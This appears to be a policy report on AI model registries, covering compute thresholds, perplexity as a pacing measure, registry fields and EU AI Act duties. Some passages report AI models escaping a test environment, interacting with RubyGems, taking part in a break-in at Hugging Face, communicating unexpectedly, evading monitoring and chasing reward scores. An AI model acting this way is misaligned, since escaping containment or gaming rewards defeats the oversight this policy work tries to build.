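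David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he estimates that the leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times more, and expects the threshold's costs to fall on smaller developers, which would help the best-funded laboratories. In October he had made a similar complaint about a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His estimate may be right for the largest models, but McCandlish's disclosure shows that a model can be at the frontier with less than a tenth of that compute. His worry about small firms is stronger for later years than for 2026, because a run of 10^25 FLOP already costs only about $14 million on the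 assumptions in the table, and the price will fall as chips improve.

### Getting more from the same compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, such as better network designs, cleaner data and better learning procedures. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If the halving time is T, the compute needed falls by a factor of k after

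t = T × log₂(k)

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months, a tenfold fall takes log₂(10), or about 3.32, halvings, which is about 27 months. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would need only 10^25 by the spring of 2028. The same fall would take 17 months with a halving time of five months, and nearly four years with a halving time of fourteen months.

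The largest training runs have also grown, by a factor of about four each year according to Heim and Koessler. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, better methods add a factor of about 2.8 a year. Together, the two trends multiply "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods, by about eleven each year. A threshold in effective compute would track ability more closely, but regulators would first have to know how efficient each developer's methods were, and developers guard that information.

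The eight-month estimate predates the gains of 2026, and the newer evidence is less systematic. Nesov guesses that methods introduced that year made pre-training about three times as efficient, a gain that would have taken about 13 months at the older rate. Nesov thinks a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0, which might have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would now need about 10^26. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

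Heim and Koessler thought that better efficiency would weaken a threshold gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. That seems right if efficiency improves steadily. It is less reassuring if a single developer makes a large gain in secret, because officials would learn of it only when the company chose to tell them, as Anthropic did.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later stages used so little. They reported that these stages typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that the highest known share was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. But they also reported that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If both figures are right, work after pre-training can greatly improve a model while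 adding little to its total compute, so a count of operations will not reflect the improvement.

OpenAI's reasoning models suggest that a training-compute threshold can miss highly capable models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to work through a question before answering, and it did much better than other leading models in mathematics and programming. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that could beat many frontier models at the same tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding, and they doubt that it crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. By the middle of 2025, industry observers estimated that post-training used 10% to 20% of all training compute and expected the share to rise.

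Counting reinforcement learning, as the EU and California do, solves only part of the problem. Models like o1 also perform better when they have more time to think, which developers and customers set after training. Ansari found that none of the thresholds he surveyed in the EU, the United States and Britain took account of computation at the time of use. He suggests that a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. Computation at the time of use clearly can reduce the training needed, but the hundredfold saving is much less certain because he offers it as an illustration and does not measure it.

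Legislators cannot fix the threshold by adding the compute used to run a model to the compute used to train it. Unlike training compute, which is a property of the model, the compute used to run it varies with every customer and question. A total that included all use would grow with a model's popularity, so a mediocre chatbot with enough customers would eventually cross any threshold.

### Models that learn from other models

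When a company trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the EU does not count the compute used to train the larger model. This method also lets one company benefit from another's spending. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not follow so closely. Besides training on the outputs of American models, these laboratories adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, and train on the same specialised data and exercises at lower cost.

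The first model with a new and dangerous ability will probably have taken a lot of compute to train, so it will probably be above the reporting threshold. Later models can reach the same ability with less compute, so some may fall below it. A registry based on the threshold would then give officials early warning of the ability but an incomplete list of the models that have it.

Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to stay under a threshold while building a highly capable model. Besides using extra compute when the model runs, a developer can fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model, reuse parts of existing models or expand a model it already has. Rules on cumulative compute cover some of these cases, but only if the developer knows how much compute went into the model it started from.

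### Capability tests, size, data and revenue

The most direct alternative to a compute threshold is to test what a model can do. The 2023 registry proposal by Hadfield and colleagues set its threshold slightly above GPT-4's abilities. But a developer cannot test a model before training it, and a small company would have to run the tests just to find out whether the law applied. Tests also go out of date. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. One purpose of reporting is to help settle that disagreement, so a law that covered only models already proven dangerous would come too late.

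Model size and the amount of training data are both easy to count, but each is less informative than training compute, which for a dense language model is roughly six times their product. A threshold on size alone would treat a model trained on 1 trillion tokens the same as an equally large one trained on 15 trillion. Neither size nor the amount of data changes much when a developer adds reinforcement learning, and neither reflects data quality.

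Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users as a second test, because a widely used model can do widespread harm even if it is not especially capable. Under the AI Act, the Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as one with systemic risk, based on criteria that include its size, data, test results and reach. The law presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Officials can apply a user-count test only after release, so it can supplement an early filter but not replace it.

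Revenue is a common test in other areas of law, and auditors already check it. SB 53 uses it alongside compute: its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Revenue separates start-ups from large companies well, but it works badly for a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has nothing to sell yet.

### Covering companies instead of models

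Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to large AI developers as organisations. A company would be covered if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passed a certain amount. They expect this to cover perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. Banking and insurance law already works this way, partly because the products change faster than legislators can define them.

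Critics of compute thresholds argue mainly that training compute is hard to define. They ask whether compute should count twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether it should count at all when an experimental technique brings no improvement. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, nobody can say exactly when training ends. A registered model might also discover a much more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the successor must also be registered, and whether the answer changes if people did half the work. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training around the answers.

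A threshold based on the company's spending avoids these questions and covers small but capable models such as o1-mini. It also suits risks that a rule about a particular model would not naturally cover, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems or a competitor stealing its training methods.

A spending test has counting problems too. A conglomerate would have to separate its spending on AI research from its other engineering costs, and a developer might split the work among affiliates. The test could also miss a low-spending imitator whose model is nearly as good as the leaders'. Above all, it determines who must report but not what they must report. If a large company had to register every model it trained, including small classifiers and failed experiments, officials would struggle to find the important ones.

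A registry works better with both a company-size test and a compute threshold than with either alone. The size test can determine which companies file, and a fairly low compute threshold can determine which of their models need an entry. Anthropic's recommendation of 10^25 FLOP for large developers has roughly this form. It would address much of Sacks's objection if the law defined "large" to exclude start-ups.

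### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's leaders, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposal goes further than reporting because it aims to slow development at agreed points, but a legislature could also use perplexity to decide who must report.

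To calculate perplexity, a developer gives the model text that it has not trained on and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity and reports that it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce important new results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

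Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train a model, even if the model's compute does not change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who for this reason thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Older experiments support this view. On 74 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, perplexity strongly predicted how well a model learned from examples in its instructions, whatever the model's size.

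Comparing companies is harder, because developers use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Microsoft could report a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it had access to OpenAI's test set and used the same tokens. A regulator would need a common test text and would have to keep it secret, since a model trained on it would score too well. Measuring loss in bits per byte of text would remove the effect of different tokens. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and as models approach it, small improvements may correspond to large gains in ability.

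On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve and argued against using loss as a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, finds loss very useful in research, for instance to forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but says it does not reflect reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

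| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Loss also did not track capability at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki had already listed this weakness, so OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mainly about how serious it is.

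In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as at the frontier of such models (range 35% to 75%). If so, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a cap pushed them to focus entirely on post-training. Kaplan worries about the same incentive, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores.

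*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one either, because perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Kaplan would combine several other checks, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors who work inside the companies.

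Perplexity has a further problem as a test for who must report, though it matters less for a limit on development. A developer learns a model's perplexity only by training the model, and no cloud company can confirm it from its records. Compute is a worse measure of ability, but developers can use it to tell in advance whether the law will apply. A registry could use compute to decide who files and ask for the model's loss on a common test text in each entry. Officials could then compare the loss with the compute and notice unusually efficient models.

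### Changing a threshold

Heim and Koessler give reasons for both lowering and raising thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them, since the same ability takes less compute each year. Regulators should raise them if models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper chips bring in many small firms that cannot afford the paperwork. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack.

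Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council object within three months, or six if they extend the period. The 10^23 figure is easier to change because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines. The Commission can also designate an individual model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not.

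Only California's legislature can change the 10^26 threshold in SB 53, although from 2027 the state's Department of Technology will review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. Biden's order had let the Secretary of Commerce change its threshold. That procedure is faster, which suits a number that becomes outdated by a factor of ten in a little over two years, but it also lets an official widen the law's reach considerably without a vote. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even an expert agency could keep a compute threshold useful, because updating the number doesn't account for abilities that come from reinforcement learning or longer thinking.

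Instead of setting a fixed threshold, a legislature could cover every model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, whereas the number covered by a fixed threshold would keep growing. Older and weaker kinds of model would drop out automatically. However, the rule would also miss a model with dangerous abilities that used relatively little compute, once the largest training runs had grown far enough. Developers also could not tell whether they were covered without knowing their competitors' secret compute totals. An agency that already received those totals through a registry could calculate the threshold each year and publish it as a single figure.

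## What an entry contains, when it is filed and what counts as one model

Once a threshold has determined which developers must report, what officials learn depends on the form those developers fill in. McKernon and colleagues propose the most complete form so far, with eleven groups of fields. They kept only questions they could tie to one of the registry's purposes, and dropped several that an official might well want to ask.

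### The fields

| Field | What the developer files | Permitted error | What an official can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, company or tax number, address, emergency contact, a unique name for each version, its status and release date | none stated | Whom to call, and which version a complaint is about |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can get the parameters, training data and source code | none stated | Whether the developer could still withdraw the model |
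| Size | Total parameters, and average active parameters over a wide range of inputs | 10% for the total | Who could afford to run a copy |
| Compute | FLOP for training, retraining, fine-tuning and post-training | 10% | How the model compares with others and with the threshold |
| Data | Number of tokens, and types of data chosen from a list | 5% | Whether the model learned from sensitive material, such as genetic sequences |
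| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, major innovations, kinds of input and output | none stated | How to interpret the size and compute |
| Hardware | Combined speed of the computers used, and the name of any cloud provider | none stated | Which outside company might hold records |
| Security | Protection of the parameters, training data and source code | none stated | How hard the model would be to steal |
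| Evaluations | Tests the developer ran, with methods, scores and risks found | none stated | Which dangerous abilities the developer looked for |
| Uses | A few plain sentences, other major uses found in development, links to manuals | none stated | Which other regulators should take an interest |
| Monitoring | Safety indicators the developer tracks after release, the levels that trigger a response, and the response | none stated | Whether anyone would notice a problem |

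The openness field matters because a developer cannot recall a downloaded model, and users can remove its safety training. Researchers did this cheaply to Meta's Llama 2 by fine-tuning it, producing a version called BadLlama. Experts disagree about whether open models should face heavier or lighter rules. McKernon and colleagues lean towards heavier ones, while the EU exempts some open models from part of its paperwork. A legislature needs the same facts whichever approach it takes.

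The permitted errors are less well thought out. The proposal allows a 10% error in the total parameter count, which is generous because a developer knows that number exactly. It sets no allowance for the active count, which is harder to report because it is an average over many inputs. Reported compute must be within 10% of an independent assessment, but the two standard methods of estimating compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so an honest developer could fail the check if the assessor used the other method. The European Commission's 30% margin is more realistic. A registry with a 10% margin would have to prescribe one method for everybody.

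The form's fields also allow only one of the two possible checks on reported compute. An official can compare it roughly with an estimate based on the model's size and token count. If the size is 10% too high, the token count 5% too high and the reported compute 10% too low, the estimate exceeds the reported compute by about 28%, even though every figure is within its allowance. The official cannot also calculate compute from the hardware, because the form asks for the combined speed of the chips but not for the training time or utilisation. Developers could add those two numbers with almost no effort.

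### What the authors left out

The largest omission is the source of the training data. Developers would tick types of data, such as text, video, labelled images of people or information on the toxicity of chemicals, but would not name sources or say whether the material was under copyright. McKernon and colleagues reasoned that companies guard their datasets as a competitive advantage and that disclosure could expose them to lawsuits, so asking for it might provoke enough opposition to delay the whole registry. The EU made a different political judgement and requires a public summary of training content.

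Developers would withhold detailed lists of equipment, which could help a saboteur, as well as the location of their data centres. Governments do not always protect sensitive sites. The paper gives the example of a nun and two other pacifists who got into a facility holding 100 tons of enriched uranium and stayed for several hours. It recommends asking for the number and make of the chips, but less strongly than it recommends asking for the other hardware facts.

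They also rejected a drop-down menu for architecture because new designs appear too often for a fixed list. Developers would instead describe the architecture precisely enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones. A developer could easily write a vague description, and an official would have trouble proving that it was too vague.

No test is compulsory, so the evaluation field contains only the tests the developer chose to run, with results for individual questions where possible. McKernon and colleagues worry that people will take any test as proof of safety. Optional testing also gives developers a reason to test less, because a developer who tests thoroughly and finds problems ends up with a longer and more alarming entry than one who tests little. Officials would therefore have to treat a thin evaluation section as a warning sign.

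The proposal makes some facts about the company optional, including its revenue from the model, insurance, foreign ownership and major clients. An official dealing with an accident would probably want to know who the major clients are. If the registry requires business customers to look up their models, its search log could supply part of that list.

### Before training, during training or before release

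McKernon and colleagues set the filing deadline at public release, whether as a download or over the internet, because by then the developer knows the final compute and has test results to report. An earlier deadline would require entries for experimental models that are never released. Release also gives far more people access to a model, and some of them will look for ways to misuse it.

Other industries usually register products earlier. A drug company files with the FDA before it begins clinical trials, a pesticide maker registers before it starts manufacturing, and American regulators review a nuclear plant from the design stage. McKernon and colleagues see the common principle as registering a product before it can harm the public. They concede that an AI model might do harm before release, if it escaped control during testing or if somebody stole it. In the long run they want officials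 to see models during development, but think this would need far more government capacity than existed in 2024.

President Biden's 2023 order set the earliest filing time. According to a review of AI regulation by Convergence Analysis, the research group that published the 2024 design, the order covered "ongoing or planned" training. China's rules for algorithms that can sway public opinion set the latest filing time, giving providers ten days after publication to file.

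In the EU, when a developer must file depends on its own compute forecast. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate total compute before the main pre-training run begins, since it has to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the duty to notify begins when the developer can foresee crossing that threshold. For a company planning a very large model, this is much the same as filing before training, but a company that crosses the threshold through later reinforcement learning may file after the model is on sale.

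A notice filed at the start of training would give officials time to arrange their own tests of the model or ask how the company would protect it from theft. Meta's chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B correspond to about 78 days on its cluster, and fine-tuning and testing came afterwards.

If a developer filed before training, much of the form would be blank or wrong. The developer can give its identity, the planned size and compute, the hardware and the security measures. But it has no test results, may not have decided whether to publish the parameters, and may abandon the run. The Commission does let a developer that wants to argue its model poses no systemic risk submit forecasts of benchmark scores based on scaling laws.

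The sensible arrangement is to require a short notice when the main pre-training run begins and the full entry before release. Early figures are too unreliable for a full entry, but a planned compute total does no harm as long as the registry labels it as a plan. The EU's notice is already short, as it has to contain only the compute estimate and an account of how the developer reached it.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the following six months. McKernon and colleagues objected that such frequent reports on plans would put constant pressure on laboratories without telling officials much about safety. A single notice per training run avoids that problem.

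### Models that never leave the company

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's August technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model." Under the 2024 design, OpenAI would never have had to register this model, because it never meant to give the public access to it.

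If registration depends on release, officials will know least about the models with the newest abilities. This gap is larger than it seemed in 2024, because companies now use their strongest models to write code and do research before anyone outside sees them, and they may never release some of them.

With an earlier deadline, officials would have known that the model existed, but they would have learned little about the danger from the 2024 form. Its security field covers theft of the parameters, data or code by outsiders. No field covers how the developer stops a model from getting out while staff are testing it, and the monitoring field applies only from release onward. According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, security experts found that OpenAI staff had seen models communicating in unexpected ways during tests in May and June and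 had let the training continue. Officials could have asked about this if the company had been required to report test results as they came in and had thought the behaviour worth reporting.

Whether the EU's duties already cover such models is disputed. The case against rests mainly on the text of the AI Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Huxiu concludes that these definitions together leave real doubt about whether the duties to test a model, document it and report serious incidents cover testing before release. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of official answers about the Act, lists research, development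 and prototyping before release among the exemptions.

The Commission nevertheless maintains that the duties apply. Its guidelines treat a model's life as starting with the main pre-training run and require developers of models with systemic risk to assess the dangers from then on. The Act's text partly supports this, since a developer must notify the Commission of a large model before it finishes training, and therefore before selling it. But this argument is weaker for a model that the developer does not plan to release.

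The guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot might qualify, while a model that only takes part in security tests probably would not. Separately, the guidelines treat everything that a developer builds from one main pre-training run as the same model. If a research model came from the same run as a product already on sale, the developer's duties for the product would arguably extend to it. To apply this rule, a regulator would need to know which run the research model came from, which a registry could record in one line.

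Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, finds that internal models are "not obviously" within the Act, whereas California's SB 53 expressly mentions internal use. Apollo sets out four readings of the Act that could cover them. Under one, a developer that makes an internal system available for its own use in the EU could be "putting into service" an AI system, which the Act regulates. That reading could still exclude an American company that tests a model entirely in the United States, even if the model then attacked a European firm.

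Officials and legislators disagree publicly about whether the Act applies during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, say that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. That power would help officials impose penalties after a model has escaped, but it would not give them a list of internal models beforehand.

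Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict a model's sale in the EU, or to withdraw or recall the model, but none of these remedies affects a model that was never for sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), traces the difficulty to the Act's origins in product law and sees no consensus on how the powers apply during testing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can always say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. An official could check that claim only with a record of which models the company has and how they are related.

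So far the Commission has acted as if the duties apply. OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required on a May incident, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. By October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If either company challenges the result, a court may have to settle what the definitions mean.

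A registry law written today could avoid the argument by requiring developers to file when a model's main pre-training run begins, without reference to the market. Every large model has such a run, whether or not the developer releases it, so the duty would cover internal models. Some American states instead have large developers report on the risks of internal use.

### Why one name can cover fifty models

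When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, the name covered eight models of very different sizes, trained on different amounts of data and, in some cases, adapted for different purposes. OpenAI offered only some of them to the public. Since then, the number of models that could reasonably be called GPT-3 has grown to at least fifty. A full entry for each would create too much paperwork for both the developer and the agency, but a single entry written in 2020 would soon have been wrong.

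The FDA faces a similar problem in deciding which drugs can share an application. It lets a manufacturer file one application for pills that differ only in strength, but asks for a separate one if the drug enters the body in a different way. McKernon and colleagues adapt this approach by letting a developer group versions of a model into a family. For each measure, the entry describes the most capable version, so its size might come from one version and its compute from another. Developers report the other versions by name only.

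A developer would have to file a complete new submission when a version exceeds the family's previous best by 20% in size, total compute or amount of training data. It would also have to do so if the version scored 20% higher on a test of a dangerous ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks or copying itself to other computers, or passed a set mark. According to the proposal itself, reliable tests of this kind do not yet exist, so for now the requirement would depend almost entirely on the other three measures.

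Two years after the first registration, any new version has to start a new family, because better methods may have made it far more capable at the same size. Elsewhere the paper gives three years as an example for refiling. Developers must also check each entry twice a year, even if they have released nothing. Otherwise, a company could weaken the security around an old model, or offer it to customers in a new way, without updating the record.

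Developers have an incentive to put all their models into one family. To discourage this, every version in a family must have the same openness status and meet the same security requirements, and any stricter rule that one version triggers applies to all of them. A developer with one risky model would therefore want to keep it in a separate family from its harmless ones.

### A model updated three times

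Suppose a registry uses these family rules with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In January, a developer releases version 1.0 of a dense model with 200 billion parameters, pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens and then trained on 2 trillion more in reinforcement learning. At six operations per parameter per pre-training token and ten per reinforcement learning token, the total is 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Updates in April and August each add 3 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, or 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP. In November, the developer trains a smaller model from scratch, calls it version 1.3 and lets anyone download it.

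| Version | Parameters | Total compute (FLOP) | Training tokens | What the developer files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, January | 200 billion | 4.0 × 10^25 | 32 trillion | Full entry |
| 1.1, April | 200 billion | 4.6 × 10^25 | 35 trillion | Name only |
| 1.2, August | 200 billion | 5.2 × 10^25 | 38 trillion | Depends on the baseline |
| 1.3, November | 60 billion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 30 trillion | Full entry in a new family |

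Version 1.1 uses 15% more compute than version 1.0, which is below the 20% trigger. It could still be much better at finding flaws in software, since reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model with little compute. In July the developer does its half-yearly check and confirms that the January entry is still accurate.

The rule is ambiguous for version 1.2, which used 30% more compute than version 1.0 but only 13% more than version 1.1. If the family's "previous best" includes versions that the developer reported by name only, the developer need not file again. Four successive 19% increases would then double the compute without a new submission. The rule should compare each version with the last one that had a full entry, which would make a new entry necessary for version 1.2.

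Measurement error loosens the rule further. If a developer overstated the old total by 10% and understated the new one by 10%, both within the allowance, real growth of up to 46% would be reported as less than 20%.

Version 1.3 is smaller on every measure, so if size were the only test, the developer could report just its name. But its parameters are public and those of the other versions are not, so it cannot belong to the same family. Because it is also over the threshold, it needs its own entry. If the developer had kept the parameters private, officials would have received only its name, even though it might be as good as version 1.0.

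The Commission instead treats versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 as one model because they all come from one main pre-training run, and the developer has to keep its documentation up to date through every change, however small. Version 1.3 has its own run, so it is a separate model and needs its own notification. The EU approach prevents arguments about percentages or families, but a customer's complaint about "the model" could refer to any of three versions. A registry could use the EU's boundary and still require a unique name for each version.

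Other companies may also download version 1.3 and modify it. Under the guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, a limit of about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP here. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is instead a third of the relevant EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large, so nearly all altered copies of an open model would have no record of their own.

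## The European Union: notification, documentation and a public list

The EU has no model registry of the kind that McKernon and colleagues designed. The AI Act spreads similar information over four places: a notice to the European Commission about each very large model, a file that the developer keeps, a public summary of the training data, and a public list of models with systemic risk. Suppose, for example, that a developer plans to train a dense language model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The Commission's formula puts its training compute at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

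### Notice, objection and designation

The EU AI Act's *Article 52* gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches the threshold or they learn that it will. Developers can usually tell before training ends, as the Act's *Recital 112* notes. If a developer forecasts on 1 March that a model will reach the threshold, the notice is due by 15 March, when training may not have started. The developer sends the notice through EU SEND, a secure file-transfer system. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers also use EU SEND to file incident reports and safety documents.

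The developer may object in the same notice, but it must show that the model, although above the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for example because it is much less capable than the leading models. Otherwise, the Commission must reject the objection.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that objects still has the extra duties until it hears that the Commission has accepted its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties count from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A developer that stopped assessing risks while it waited for an answer could therefore have been breaking the law the whole time.

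The Commission can designate models below the threshold, as well as models whose developers failed to notify the Commission. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a designation by sending an alert. Six months after the designation, the developer may ask for a reassessment, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

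Designation is the Act's main remedy for models that become very capable with little compute that counts toward the threshold, but it has not been a priority. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports on an internal document from February 2026 in which the Commission postponed work on the designation criteria. The Commission can still designate models under the criteria already in the Act's Annex XIII, but developers just below the threshold will find it harder to predict when it will do so.

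### The missing list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. This requirement has applied since August 2025, but as of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published a list. An online claim that a first list came out in May 2026 has no official confirmation.

The law already presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, so the Commission could list the models that developers have notified without any new criteria. The postponed work on designation therefore does not explain the gap. The Act also allows the Commission to protect trade secrets when it publishes. That is a good reason to leave out a model still in training, since competitors may not know that it exists, but a weak reason to leave out one that anyone can buy.

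The Act does not specify what the list must show about each model, so names alone would be enough. A business choosing a supplier could still use the list to see whether a developer has to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. Researchers could compare the names with their own estimates of training compute and ask about any missing models. But the Act does not require customers to look a model up before they use it, so the list would put much less pressure on developers than the registry in the 2024 proposal.

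The number of notifications is also unknown. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of official answers, the Commission says only that the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The nearest thing to an official figure is from October 2026. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said then that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models.

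Ten companies could easily have notified several dozen models, since some of them release a new one every few months. However, models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply with the Act until 2 August 2027. Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025, before the 2025 cutoff, so a list published today could be much shorter than Epoch AI's.

### The file that the developer keeps

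Article 53 requires two sets of documents for every general-purpose model, including those far below 10^25 FLOP. The first, set out in Annex XI, is for the authorities and covers the model's design, training process, data, compute and energy use. The second, set out in Annex XII, is for companies that build products on the model and covers what it can do and how to connect it to their software. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from both unless the model has systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to become its provider documents only its own changes.

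The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines the two sets of documentation in one form. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories may record the same information in their own document instead. They must keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market.

Companies that build on the model receive their part of the form without asking, and the developer should answer further questions within 14 days. The AI Office receives its part only if it asks. Each request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and can cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office, typically when they are investigating a high-risk product that one company has built on another's model.

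The AI Office therefore has no database of these forms to search. For the invented model, it would have the compute estimate from the notice and, if the developer had signed the code, a safety framework and a report on the model's risks, which signatories submit without being asked. The parameter count, token count and training time would stay with the developer. An official who wanted, as McKernon and colleagues imagined, to find every model similar to a worrying one would have to write to each developer and justify each question. The advantage is that a thief who broke into the AI Office's files would find much less.

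### How exact each figure has to be

The *Model Documentation Form* states who may see each entry and often specifies a less exact version for national authorities. The table shows what the form would contain for the invented model, assuming it trained for 70 days on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
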